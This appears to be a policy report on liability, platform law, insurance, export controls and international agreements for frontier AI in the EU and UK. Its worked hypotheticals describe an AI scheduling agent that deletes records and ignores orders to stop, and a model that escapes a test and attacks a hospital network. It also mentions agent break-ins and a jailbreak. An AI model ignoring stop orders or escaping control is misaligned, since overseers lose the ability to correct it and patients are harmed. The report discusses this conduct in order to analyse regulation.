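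Other victims need a contract with the company or a claim in negligence. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and foreseeable loss that the breach caused. Mondaq's *AI Liability* reports that the taskforce thinks foundation model developers are unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of their models. Since people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, a particular use may be hard to foresee, so it may be harder to hold developers responsible for models that can do more.

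Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. After the break-ins disclosed in July, a developer would struggle to argue that an agent's escape from a test was unforeseeable.

The business committee of MPs included unclear liability and redress among its ten gaps, and reform is under way. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page sets out provisional proposals from October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products. The commission is also asking whether AI models should count as products, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). The question about models matters more for frontier developers, since many of them supply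 a model that others use to build the finished system.

One proposal goes further than the EU directive. In cases of exceptional evidential difficulty, a company would have to choose between accepting the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, and trying to rebut a presumption of defect (Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026)). The final report is due in late 2027, and ministers would then decide whether to legislate. Northern Ireland must implement the EU directive now, so a patient in Belfast may soon have a stronger claim than one in Leeds.

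### One agent in two hospitals

Suppose that in 2027 hospitals in Budapest and Leeds both buy the scheduling agent from the earlier example, which deletes appointments and ignores orders to stop. The seller is a Dutch software company that built the agent on the Californian developer's model. In each city, a patient misses an urgent scan and has a stroke. Budapest is a useful comparison because Hungary was the first country to pass a law implementing the directive.

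The Budapest patient has suffered a personal injury, and ignoring an order to stop is probably an obvious malfunction, so the court should presume a defect. Causation is harder to prove because scheduling faults do not typically cause strokes. The patient would probably need doctors to testify that a timely scan would have prevented this one. With that evidence, the claim against the software company should succeed.

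A claim against the Californian developer is less certain because the patient must show that the model itself was defective. The developer would not be liable if it proved that the fault lay in the software company's design, for example in letting the agent delete records without asking anyone. The agent's logs might show where the fault lay, and the patient can ask the court to order their disclosure.

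The Leeds patient can't rely on the 1987 Act, since the agent is not part of a tangible product. The hospital is the easiest defendant because it cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. The taskforce thinks an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust took every reasonable step, and a similar argument might work for a scheduling agent. The trust would pay first and could then seek a contribution from the software company, but the frontier developer might never pay.

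The table adds some variations:

| What happened | Budapest, under the directive | Leeds, under English law |
|---|---|---|
| A patient had a stroke | Good claim against the software company, possible claim against the developer | Reasonable claim against the hospital, difficult claim against the developer |
| A patient lost a day's wages but was not hurt | No claim | Very unlikely |
| The hospital paid staff overtime to rebuild its schedule | No claim, so it depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
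| A criminal used the model to shut down the hospital's computers, injuring a patient | Possible, if the model's safeguards were defective | Only in extreme circumstances |
| An unreleased model escaped from a test in California and did the same | No claim | Possible in negligence |

The last two matter most for frontier risk. The directive does not reduce a developer's liability just because a criminal who misused its model contributed to the harm. But the patient first has to show that the safeguards fell below what people are entitled to expect. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it tested, so the developer could argue that nobody does better. A court might answer that the whole industry falls short. In England, the taskforce would expect a claim to fail unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse.

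If an unreleased model escapes, the developer has a complete defence under the directive, because it never placed the model on the EU market or put it into service there. A claimant would probably do better under ordinary negligence law, which is based on conduct rather than products.

### The withdrawn directive and Italy's substitute

The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the hospital's overtime claim. Businesses can't claim under it, and neither can people whose losses are purely financial. Both groups have to rely on contracts or on national fault-based liability laws.

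The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make fault claims easier. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, it would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. A 2024 study for the Parliament recommended extending it to general-purpose AI. But the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, and the Commission withdrew it in October 2025 after citing "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states (Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025)).

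Italy has since adopted some of the same ideas. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree in force since 30 September 2026. In claims over breaches of the AI Act, Italian courts presume that the breach caused the damage, and they can order a company to disclose system logs and risk management documents. Victims can also sue a company's liability insurer directly.

The decree's criminal penalties attracted more attention, but they cover only high-risk AI systems, and only where someone endangers life or safety. Those who can commit the offence include:

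- people who design, train, produce or sell such a system and omit required safeguards, either intentionally or through gross negligence;
- professional users who intentionally omit the required human oversight;
- anyone who unlawfully alters such a system.

A general-purpose model is not automatically a high-risk system, so most frontier developers will rarely be covered. Prosecutors may also have little to enforce at first, because the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements to December 2027 or later. The decree allows fines of up to 1,000 "quotas" per company, each worth at most €1,549, or about €1.5 million. It also allows a ban on public contracts, which would worry a large developer more.

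### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The designation applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026), OpenAI then had four months to start assessing and reducing risks such as illegal content, harm to minors, and threats to elections or public security. It must also have an independent audit every year and give vetted researchers access to data.

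The Commission has already fined companies under the DSA, including the shopping platforms Temu (€200 million in June) and AliExpress (€550 million in July).

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. Most conversations need not involve a web search. They argue that the chat function may still be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. This reading is sensible because the same model writes the answers in both cases, but the Commission has not settled the question.

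Even on the broad reading, the DSA regulates a service and its effects on the public. OpenAI might have to consider whether ChatGPT helps people plan attacks, but it would not have to assess a prototype in its laboratory or what a corporate customer does with the same model in its own software. Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, notes that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot under the Act. The extra duties depend on the number of users, which is a poor guide to danger. A more capable model with 10 million European users would have none of them.

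### Grok and the Online Safety Act

The Commission had already used the DSA against a frontier developer's chatbot, through the platform that offered it. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X after people used Grok, the model made by X's sister company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and children. X was already designated as a very large platform, so it had to assess the risks of Grok's new functions before adding them. Few duties in platform law apply before launch, and this one applied only because Grok was part of a very large platform.

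Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its own investigation into X that month under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act covers search services, pornography services and services where users share content, and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. It did not cover every chatbot, and Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, although the images might be identical to those on X.

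Ministers' new power to amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content is meant to close this gap. They must consult and then obtain the approval of both Houses. Peers backed the clause in March by 83 votes to 64, according to de Wolfe in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism*. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, complained that it "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". She wanted to make it an offence to supply a chatbot without assessing whether it might help terrorists, and peers supported that by 203 to 148. The government objected that the proposed offence would apply only to UK-based companies.

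The power could eventually cover a chatbot that gives someone illegal instructions for an attack. It is poorly suited to AI agents, because an agent could illegally break into a hospital network without producing any illegal content.

### What data protection regulators have ordered

Data protection law applies earlier in a model's development than platform law does, because developers train models on personal data. It has also produced quicker results. Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI changed its service within weeks. In 2024 the Irish regulator took X to court over its use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data. In January 2025 Italy ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company said that EU law did not apply to it.

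Penalties have been less durable. In December 2024 the Italian authority finished its ChatGPT case by fining OpenAI €15 million and ordering it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. Losing access to Italian users for a month had already led OpenAI to change the product, a year and a half before the fine.

Regulators may have a stronger remedy than fines. The European Data Protection Board advised in December 2024 that national authorities could order a company to erase a model it had developed with unlawfully processed data. For a frontier developer, that would be far worse than a €15 million fine. But the order would depend on how the company obtained its data, so regulators could not use it against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon if the training data were lawful.

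### Can damages deter a catastrophe?

Liability should make companies more careful, because they expect to pay for the harm they cause. The incentive weakens once the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $30 billion, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $30 billion, so its own expected loss is $30 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be well worth the money for society, but it would cost the company $20 million a year more than it saved in expected losses.

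That calculation assumes victims can prove their case. After a pandemic, they might never find out which model helped the person responsible, especially if it was an open-weight model running on a private computer.

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. Faure and Li (2022) examined an EU proposal for it in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, before ChatGPT existed. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, makes the most detailed recent case for it in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Trout would require the major developers to insure against such events through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its members. A developer could not use an insurer of its own, because no outside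 money would then be at risk.

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that themselves. Smaller developers looked less secure in mid-2025, when Trout put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion, but Anthropic was making seven times as much by early 2026. Trout therefore sees the main benefit of insuring large developers as correcting overconfidence and the pressure to release models before rivals do. An insurer could inspect a developer's safeguards, charge more for risky practices or fund safety research.

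Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers insurers to auditors chosen by the developers, because a bad risk assessment would cost an insurer its own money. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, are more sceptical, citing the record of cyber insurance. Insurers can underprice risks to win customers or reward box-ticking. Both mistakes are more likely with frontier AI, because insurers have no past catastrophes from which to calculate premiums.

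For losses above $20 billion, somebody else would have to pay:

- **Other developers.** Oxford Law Blogs (2025) carries a proposal to make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. Each would then have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, although careful companies would pay for careless ones.
- **Investors.** AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI still lacks an agreed measure to trigger payment, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026).
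- **Taxpayers.** *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests copying American nuclear law, under which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry the next $13 billion and the government the rest.

With the nuclear figures, the government would pay more than 90% of the cost of the $200 billion disaster. It could ask for better safety in return for the guarantee. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests to help them set premiums.

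None of these schemes compensates people who have died, and none would make a developer pay the full cost of the worst outcomes. The better argument for compulsory insurance is that an insurer, with its own money at stake, would have to examine the developer before anything went wrong. If the law also barred developers from releasing a model without cover, an insurer's refusal would have much the same effect as a regulator's refusal of a licence. Ministers would have to decide whether insurers should have that power.

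## How much leverage does Europe have over foreign developers?

The instruments described so far work on a foreign developer only if it would rather comply than leave. Most developers would probably comply, because Europe is a rich market and the duties cost little by comparison. But a developer can still withhold a particular model. Europe's leverage also depends on the American government, which can forbid a developer to supply a model or threaten Europe with tariffs.

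### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book of that name. She argues that the EU can change how companies behave worldwide without negotiating with anyone. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to meet EU rules, and if one version of its product is cheaper to make than two, it follows those rules everywhere. It may then lobby its own government to impose the same rules on its rivals at home.

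Bradford sets five conditions, and frontier AI meets them unevenly:

| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| A large market | Yes, with about 450 million people |
| Capacity to enforce | Partly, because the powers are strong but the staff are few |
| Stricter rules than elsewhere | Yes, compared with US federal law |
| Targets that cannot escape by moving | Mostly, because the duties depend on where a model is sold |
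| A product that is costly to split between markets | Yes for training and testing, no for features and release dates |

The last condition explains which European rules are likely to spread. Training a frontier model costs too much for a developer to make a separate European version. If Article 55 leads the developer to test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, the results also apply to the model it sells in Texas. But a developer can easily confine other changes to Europe, such as a warning label or a blocked feature. When X settled the Irish case over Grok, it gave up Europeans' posts as training data but could still use everyone else's. The AI Act's safety duties are therefore more likely to produce a Brussels effect than most platform or data protection rules.

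The Act's effect on conduct outside Europe is harder to show. Most leading developers had safety frameworks before the Code of Practice existed. California passed a law in September 2025 that makes large frontier developers publish such frameworks and report serious incidents, but the state had its own expert review to draw on. The US federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS.

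### Releases that came late or never

A developer that finds European rules too burdensome can launch late in Europe or not at all. The figures mentioned earlier, 11% for the EU and 7% for the UK, come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper compares the European and US availability of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

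The researchers found 68 delays or non-releases. Since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, that total seems to count the EU and the UK separately. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. The UK and the EU have similar data protection laws, so the researchers think the EU's higher figure probably reflects tougher enforcement and slower guidance. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet impose fines.

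The attributions deserve some caution, because a company may blame a regulator when its product isn't ready. Meta also accounts for much of the pattern, as it delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

The delays rarely affected the best models. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked highest, though software developers could build on it immediately. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached Europe late.

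Withholding every product from the EU would also be expensive. In the earlier example, about eight weeks without EU sales would cost the Californian developer as much as the maximum AI Act fine. Holding back one model would cost less, because many customers would keep paying for the older ones. So a threat to leave altogether is hard to believe, but a threat to delay one product is quite credible.

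### Models that Washington withholds

GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than regulation. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreigners from Americans in that time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

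*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. This was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to a running model. It had not generally treated foreigners' use of software on American servers as an export, so the legal basis is open to challenge. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued.

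The directive came without published criteria and initially made no exception for allies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allied testing institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in an AI crisis.

In June, Europe had some protection because Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones. An order aimed at foreigners also cut off American businesses, which gave Washington a reason to end the order quickly. That protection may not last, because Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can tell its users apart next time, the United States could cut off Europe with much less harm to itself.

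The EU was negotiating for access to Mythos when the directive arrived. In late May, Anthropic had proposed letting ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use the model, but the two sides argued for months about the type and scope of access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, though not the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Britain's AISI, which also went without Mythos 5.1, regained access to new models in October. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House changed its mind after lobbying by Narayan.

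Both Britain and the EU therefore got access by asking for it. The AI Act would have given the EU only limited help. Article 92 lets the Commission examine a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, but it doesn't entitle ENISA to use the model to find weaknesses in hospital networks. And if the Commission demanded access while a directive like June's was in force, the developer would need an American licence to comply.

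The Commission responded with an action plan on 7 July. In it, the Commission promised a "European Blueprint" for structured access, which would guide developers on giving vetted European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. Mondaq reports that the blueprint should include contingency measures in case a supplier or government withdraws access, but will put no new duties on developers. The Commission had planned to finish it in the last quarter of 2026. Its web page *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, updated on 24 November, still described the blueprint as future work.

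Agreed terms could save the next European agency months of negotiation. They can't oblige the Commerce Department to issue a licence, so the contingency measures may be the most useful part.

One fallback is to use open-weight models, which Woodward and Rogoyski recommend alongside negotiated guarantees of access and running more models on domestic computers. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network described earlier. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

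The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer might notice a smaller gap. Kimi K3 would still be a useful backup for a European security team that lost access to Mythos. But the team would have a weaker model than an attacker who still had access to the best ones.

### Fines and tariffs

The United States also puts pressure on Europe through trade. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (Soares). *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he promised an investigation under Section 301, an American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices. The investigation had apparently not started by late November, when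 an opinion article in Townhall, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging him to open it.

There is no clear sign that the threat weakened AI enforcement. Within six weeks, the Commission had sent its first requests for information under the AI Act and designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. But it has not fined anyone under the AI Act, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that is because it fears tariffs or because, as it says, it prefers dialogue.

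US pressure has had a more visible effect on European tax policy. In June Trump threatened 100% tariffs on goods from any European country that introduced a digital services tax on American companies. According to the Russian news site The Insider, the Financial Times reported that EU officials were considering a levy on nearly all very large companies, partly to avoid singling out American ones.

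The difference is probably due to who makes the decision. All 27 member states must agree to an EU tax, so one government that fears retaliation can block it. The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, and dropping a case after a public threat would embarrass it.

European governments may also be growing less cautious. Diplomats told Politico in late November that many governments were less wary of a clash after the Republicans' midterm defeat, according to Chapman's *'Tide is turning'*. But Ireland and Malta still opposed a digital levy, and Washington was planning more investigations, including one into "digital discrimination".

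The most direct evidence from Britain is a February 2025 Guardian report that ministers had delayed their AI bill as they sought to align with the Trump administration. The report relied on unnamed Labour sources, and ministers have since given other reasons for the delay. But a government that depends on American models for its own cyber defence may hold back from regulating their developers even without being threatened.

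### What would an international agreement bind anyone to do?

If no European government can control foreign developers alone, an obvious alternative is to agree common rules with the countries where they are based. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at a summit that IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street lists four guardrails for it:

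- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham based his appeal on a letter from AISI, which said that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes AISI's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI called its forecast highly uncertain, but its judgement carries weight because it has experience testing models before release.

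The proposals and agreements now available bind almost nobody to do anything specific:

| Instrument | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|
| AISI's letter | Nothing, since it is advice to the Prime Minister |
| International standards that AISI has promised to publish before the G20 meeting in Miami | Nothing, unless a law or contract adopts them |
| Manchester Compact | Probably nothing legally, since G20 leaders usually issue political declarations |
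| Council of Europe's AI convention | Countries that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used |
| Network of AI institutes | Nothing, since members cooperate voluntarily |

The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Associated Press, 2026). Burnham may have to choose between wording vague enough for Washington to accept and a stronger text without the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

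A voluntary text could still lead to binding rules. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Signatories to the EU's Code later accepted much the same commitment, backed by the possibility of fines under the AI Act. The compact's guardrail on incident reporting could develop in the same way, since several developers have already accepted reporting deadlines under the Code. After leaving the government, Darren Jones called for a binding treaty instead, in a letter quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A treaty would produce firmer commitments, but only from the countries that ratified it.

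The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, already has a binding AI treaty. The UK, the EU and the United States all signed it in September 2024, though signing alone does not oblige a country to carry it out. Each government can apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty leaves out national defence, lets governments exempt national security activities, and largely excludes research on systems not yet made available. It creates no regulator or fines. It could strengthen the case for a British law against discriminatory AI, but it would be of little help if an unreleased model escaped from a laboratory in California.

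Cooperation between AI institutes has produced quicker results. An international network founded in November 2024 includes AISI, the AI Office and bodies from countries such as the United States, Japan and Canada. Two members, AISI and its American counterpart, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. They published their assessment a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before its deadline for releasing the parameters, so governments had some warning before anyone could download it. But two months later, despite this cooperation, the White House asked American companies to keep their models from AISI.

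### Should Britain align with the EU?

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, recommends aligning with the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems. It warns that companies may leave the UK market if Britain demands things they don't already do. With about 70 million people, Britain is also too small a market to produce its own Brussels effect.

Aligning with EU rules would let Britain impose legal duties on developers without adding much to their burden. A company that had written a Model Report for the AI Office could send a copy to London. It would have to report the hospital failure in Leeds described earlier as well as the one in Lyon. Developers would also find it hard to justify withholding a model from Britain over rules they already followed in France.

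The main drawback is that Britain would have no vote when the EU changed the 10^25 FLOP threshold or replaced the Code with a harmonised standard, and would have to follow each change or let the two systems diverge. Britain might also face American retaliation against European regulation, which a government negotiating for access to a future model like Mythos would want to avoid.

Britain would gain less from aligning with EU rules on AI than it does in other sectors. In 2025 it agreed in principle to follow EU food rules so that exporters would face fewer border checks. AI models face no such checks, so alignment would not make them easier to sell in Europe. Britain would gain more by asking for information in return. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential material with foreign "regulatory authorities" under a suitable agreement, but AISI is not a regulator. Britain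 would probably need to create a regulator or require developers to send their reports directly to the UK government.

The UK could align its rules with the EU's without having delays as often. GovAI's comparison suggests that two places with similar data protection laws can have different results, depending on how quickly regulators explain the rules and how they enforce them. A British regulator could accept EU paperwork as proof of compliance and answer developers' questions faster than Brussels does.

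Britain could also go further than the EU where EU law is unclear, for example by covering models that a developer uses only internally. Britain would have real leverage over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but much less over a developer that does its research in San Francisco and could keep its most dangerous models there.

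## How have analysts compared the instruments?

Most published comparisons cover versions of a single instrument, such as a strict and a lenient product law. Few analysts examine whether a government would do better to focus on testing, liability or data centres. Analysts also use different criteria, which explains much of their disagreement.

### The options behind the AI Act

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) sets out five ways of regulating AI that the Commission compared before proposing the AI Act. In the full assessment, the Commission judged each option by its effectiveness in meeting four objectives, its costs and benefits, its fit with other EU policies and its proportionality. The table shows how it rated the options on those objectives and on cost, compared with leaving the law unchanged.

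| Option | Safety and rights | Legal certainty | Enforcement | Single market | Cost-effective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | No better | No better | No better | Slightly better | Yes |
| Separate rules for particular problems | Slightly better | Slightly better | Slightly better | Slightly better | Yes |
| Mandatory rules for high-risk AI | Better | Better | Better | Better | Yes |
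| The same, plus voluntary codes for other AI | Better | Better | Better | Much better | Yes |
| Mandatory rules for all AI | Much better | Better | Much better | Better | No |

The Commission chose the fourth option. Rules for all AI would have protected people best, but most of the additional systems they would have covered posed little risk, and each would have cost as much to bring into compliance as a risky one.

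The choice therefore depended heavily on the cost estimate. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €100 million to €500 million by 2025. The upper figure seems to come from assuming that Europeans would invest about €66 billion in AI in 2025, that 15% of it would go on high-risk systems, and that compliance would add 5% to the cost of those systems.

€66 billion × 0.15 × 0.05 ≈ €0.5 billion

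The Commission also cited a second market forecast of about €32 billion, which would halve the estimate. If the 5% applied to all AI, the cost would be €3.3 billion. Checking that systems complied would cost another 2% to 5% of investment in high-risk AI.

Critics soon disputed the cost estimates for the EU's AI Act. *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), a report by the Center for Data Innovation at ITIF, an American technology think tank, argued that the Act would be the world's most restrictive AI regulation and impose significant costs on businesses and consumers. CEPS, which had helped write the Commission's supporting study, responded with *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021).

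Part of the confusion was about which costs to include. Haataja and Bryson (2021) point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission took its figures mainly from the supporting study but left out some categories of cost. They say the Center for Data Innovation apparently missed this.

Even an accurate estimate of compliance costs would leave out some effects of regulation. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* lists several, including heavier burdens on small firms, higher prices for consumers and changes in public trust. Some of these would make regulation look worse and others better.

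The European Commission expected national authorities to need about the same number of staff whether or not anyone checked AI systems before sale, because a regulator that skips early checks has more incidents to deal with later. If the same holds for frontier models, a shortage of staff is a weaker argument against licensing than it appears. But the Commission gave no calculation to support its estimate, and few people can evaluate a frontier model.

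The assessment is now mostly of historical interest for frontier AI, because legislators added the duties for GPAI models later, during negotiations. The Commission had planned for about ten staff at EU level to coordinate national authorities. The AI Office's evaluation unit alone has 36, and many people think that is too few. The package that looked best in 2021 also relied on a separate liability law, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025.

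### A €115 billion disagreement

The Commission's comparison for the Cloud and AI Development Act, its proposal on what public bodies buy, had more difficulty passing review than the one for the AI Act. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, approved the AI Act's on its second opinion (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*, 2021). It gave the cloud assessment a negative second opinion and let the work proceed only after a third (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026). Even then, it wanted the summary table to include the cost of moving software between providers.

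The assessment addressed Europe's lack of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign companies for the services that run on that capacity. The European Parliamentary Research Service describes these two problems as consecutive stages of one value chain. For each problem, the *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026), which consultants prepared for the European Commission, compared the existing situation with three sets of options. It combined cost-benefit analysis with multi-criteria analysis, which scores options on several scales without converting everything into money. In September, the Parliament's researchers found that the Commission had dropped a support scheme for smaller firms from its preferred plan. The Commission's estimates of that plan's costs and benefits may therefore not quite match the law it proposed.

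Migration costs soon became the main point of dispute. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports that ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, expects the Act to cost €115 billion over ten years, compared with the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the study. ECIPE attributes 69% of the cost to redesigning and rewriting software.

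According to InfoCom, ECIPE's result depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that 20% of the affected computing work will need the two strictest of the four assurance levels. The other is that the Commission will use an optional power to extend the requirements to private companies in critical sectors, and that the requirements will then cover a quarter of those companies' potential cloud use. Private companies bear about €80 billion of the estimated €115 billion. Without them, the estimate would be about €35 billion, roughly twice the Commission's figure instead of six times. ECIPE gives a range of €35.6 billion to €233 billion.

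The assumption about private companies is debatable but plausible. Matheson reports that the Parliament's lead negotiators stress sovereign cloud services for healthcare, energy and transport, where many operators are private. They also want protection to be proportionate to each activity, which could limit how often the strictest levels apply.

ECIPE did not estimate the monetary value of better security or resilience, so its study cannot show whether the Act is worth having. Irion's criticism is that the proposal would change little. The two criticisms are hard to reconcile, because if few public bodies have to leave their present suppliers, as Irion expects, there will be much less software to rewrite.

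### How independent analysts reach different rankings

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets Britain's approach beside the American and European ones and weighs economic growth and better public services against risk. The method is argument from policy history. The researchers match instruments to problems instead of choosing one overall winner:

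- For the most advanced models, they propose a flexible regulator that enforces broad principles.
- For AI tools that help design biological agents, they want defensive measures against misuse.
- For copyright, discrimination and AI agents, they would update existing law.
- For AI-generated misinformation, they think more technical work has to come first.

The Tony Blair Institute and ControlAI both favour a law on frontier safety but disagree about whether AISI should become the regulator. They differ mainly over how long developers will cooperate without being compelled to. AISI lost and regained access in autumn 2026, but that did not settle the question.

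Sastry and colleagues rank computing power first among the ingredients of AI, judging them by how easy each is to control. An analyst who started with the harm they wanted to prevent might rank biological data or DNA manufacturers first.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses the usefulness of 20 mechanisms separately from their readiness. A government that ranked them by usefulness alone would choose tools it could not use this decade.

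Trout disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about insurance, mainly over whether insurers can price a catastrophe that has never happened. The record of cyber insurance supports the sceptics, although a mutual insurer owned by developers would have less reason to cut prices to win customers.

### The case for light regulation

A general-purpose model usually does harm through a particular use, and a hospital or bank regulator understands that use better than a new AI regulator would. Britain followed this reasoning for years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that in 2017 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, advised against overarching rules for machine learning but accepted that some uses might need restricting. In 2021 the government kept that approach but promised to review two alternatives, removing some existing rules and adding new ones across all sectors.

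Another argument for light regulation is that it can be changed faster. A bad rule can stay in force after the problem it addressed has gone, as the EU's compute threshold may, whereas AISI can redesign a test in weeks. Voluntary testing has also produced useful findings, such as the jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

Regulation can also leave people without useful AI products. The Commission expected in 2021 that companies would keep serving Europe because it made up about a fifth of the world AI market. That was broadly right, but developers have since held back some releases, mostly because of data protection law. If a hospital gets a better diagnostic tool six months late, patients may die as a result, and safety statistics will not record those deaths.

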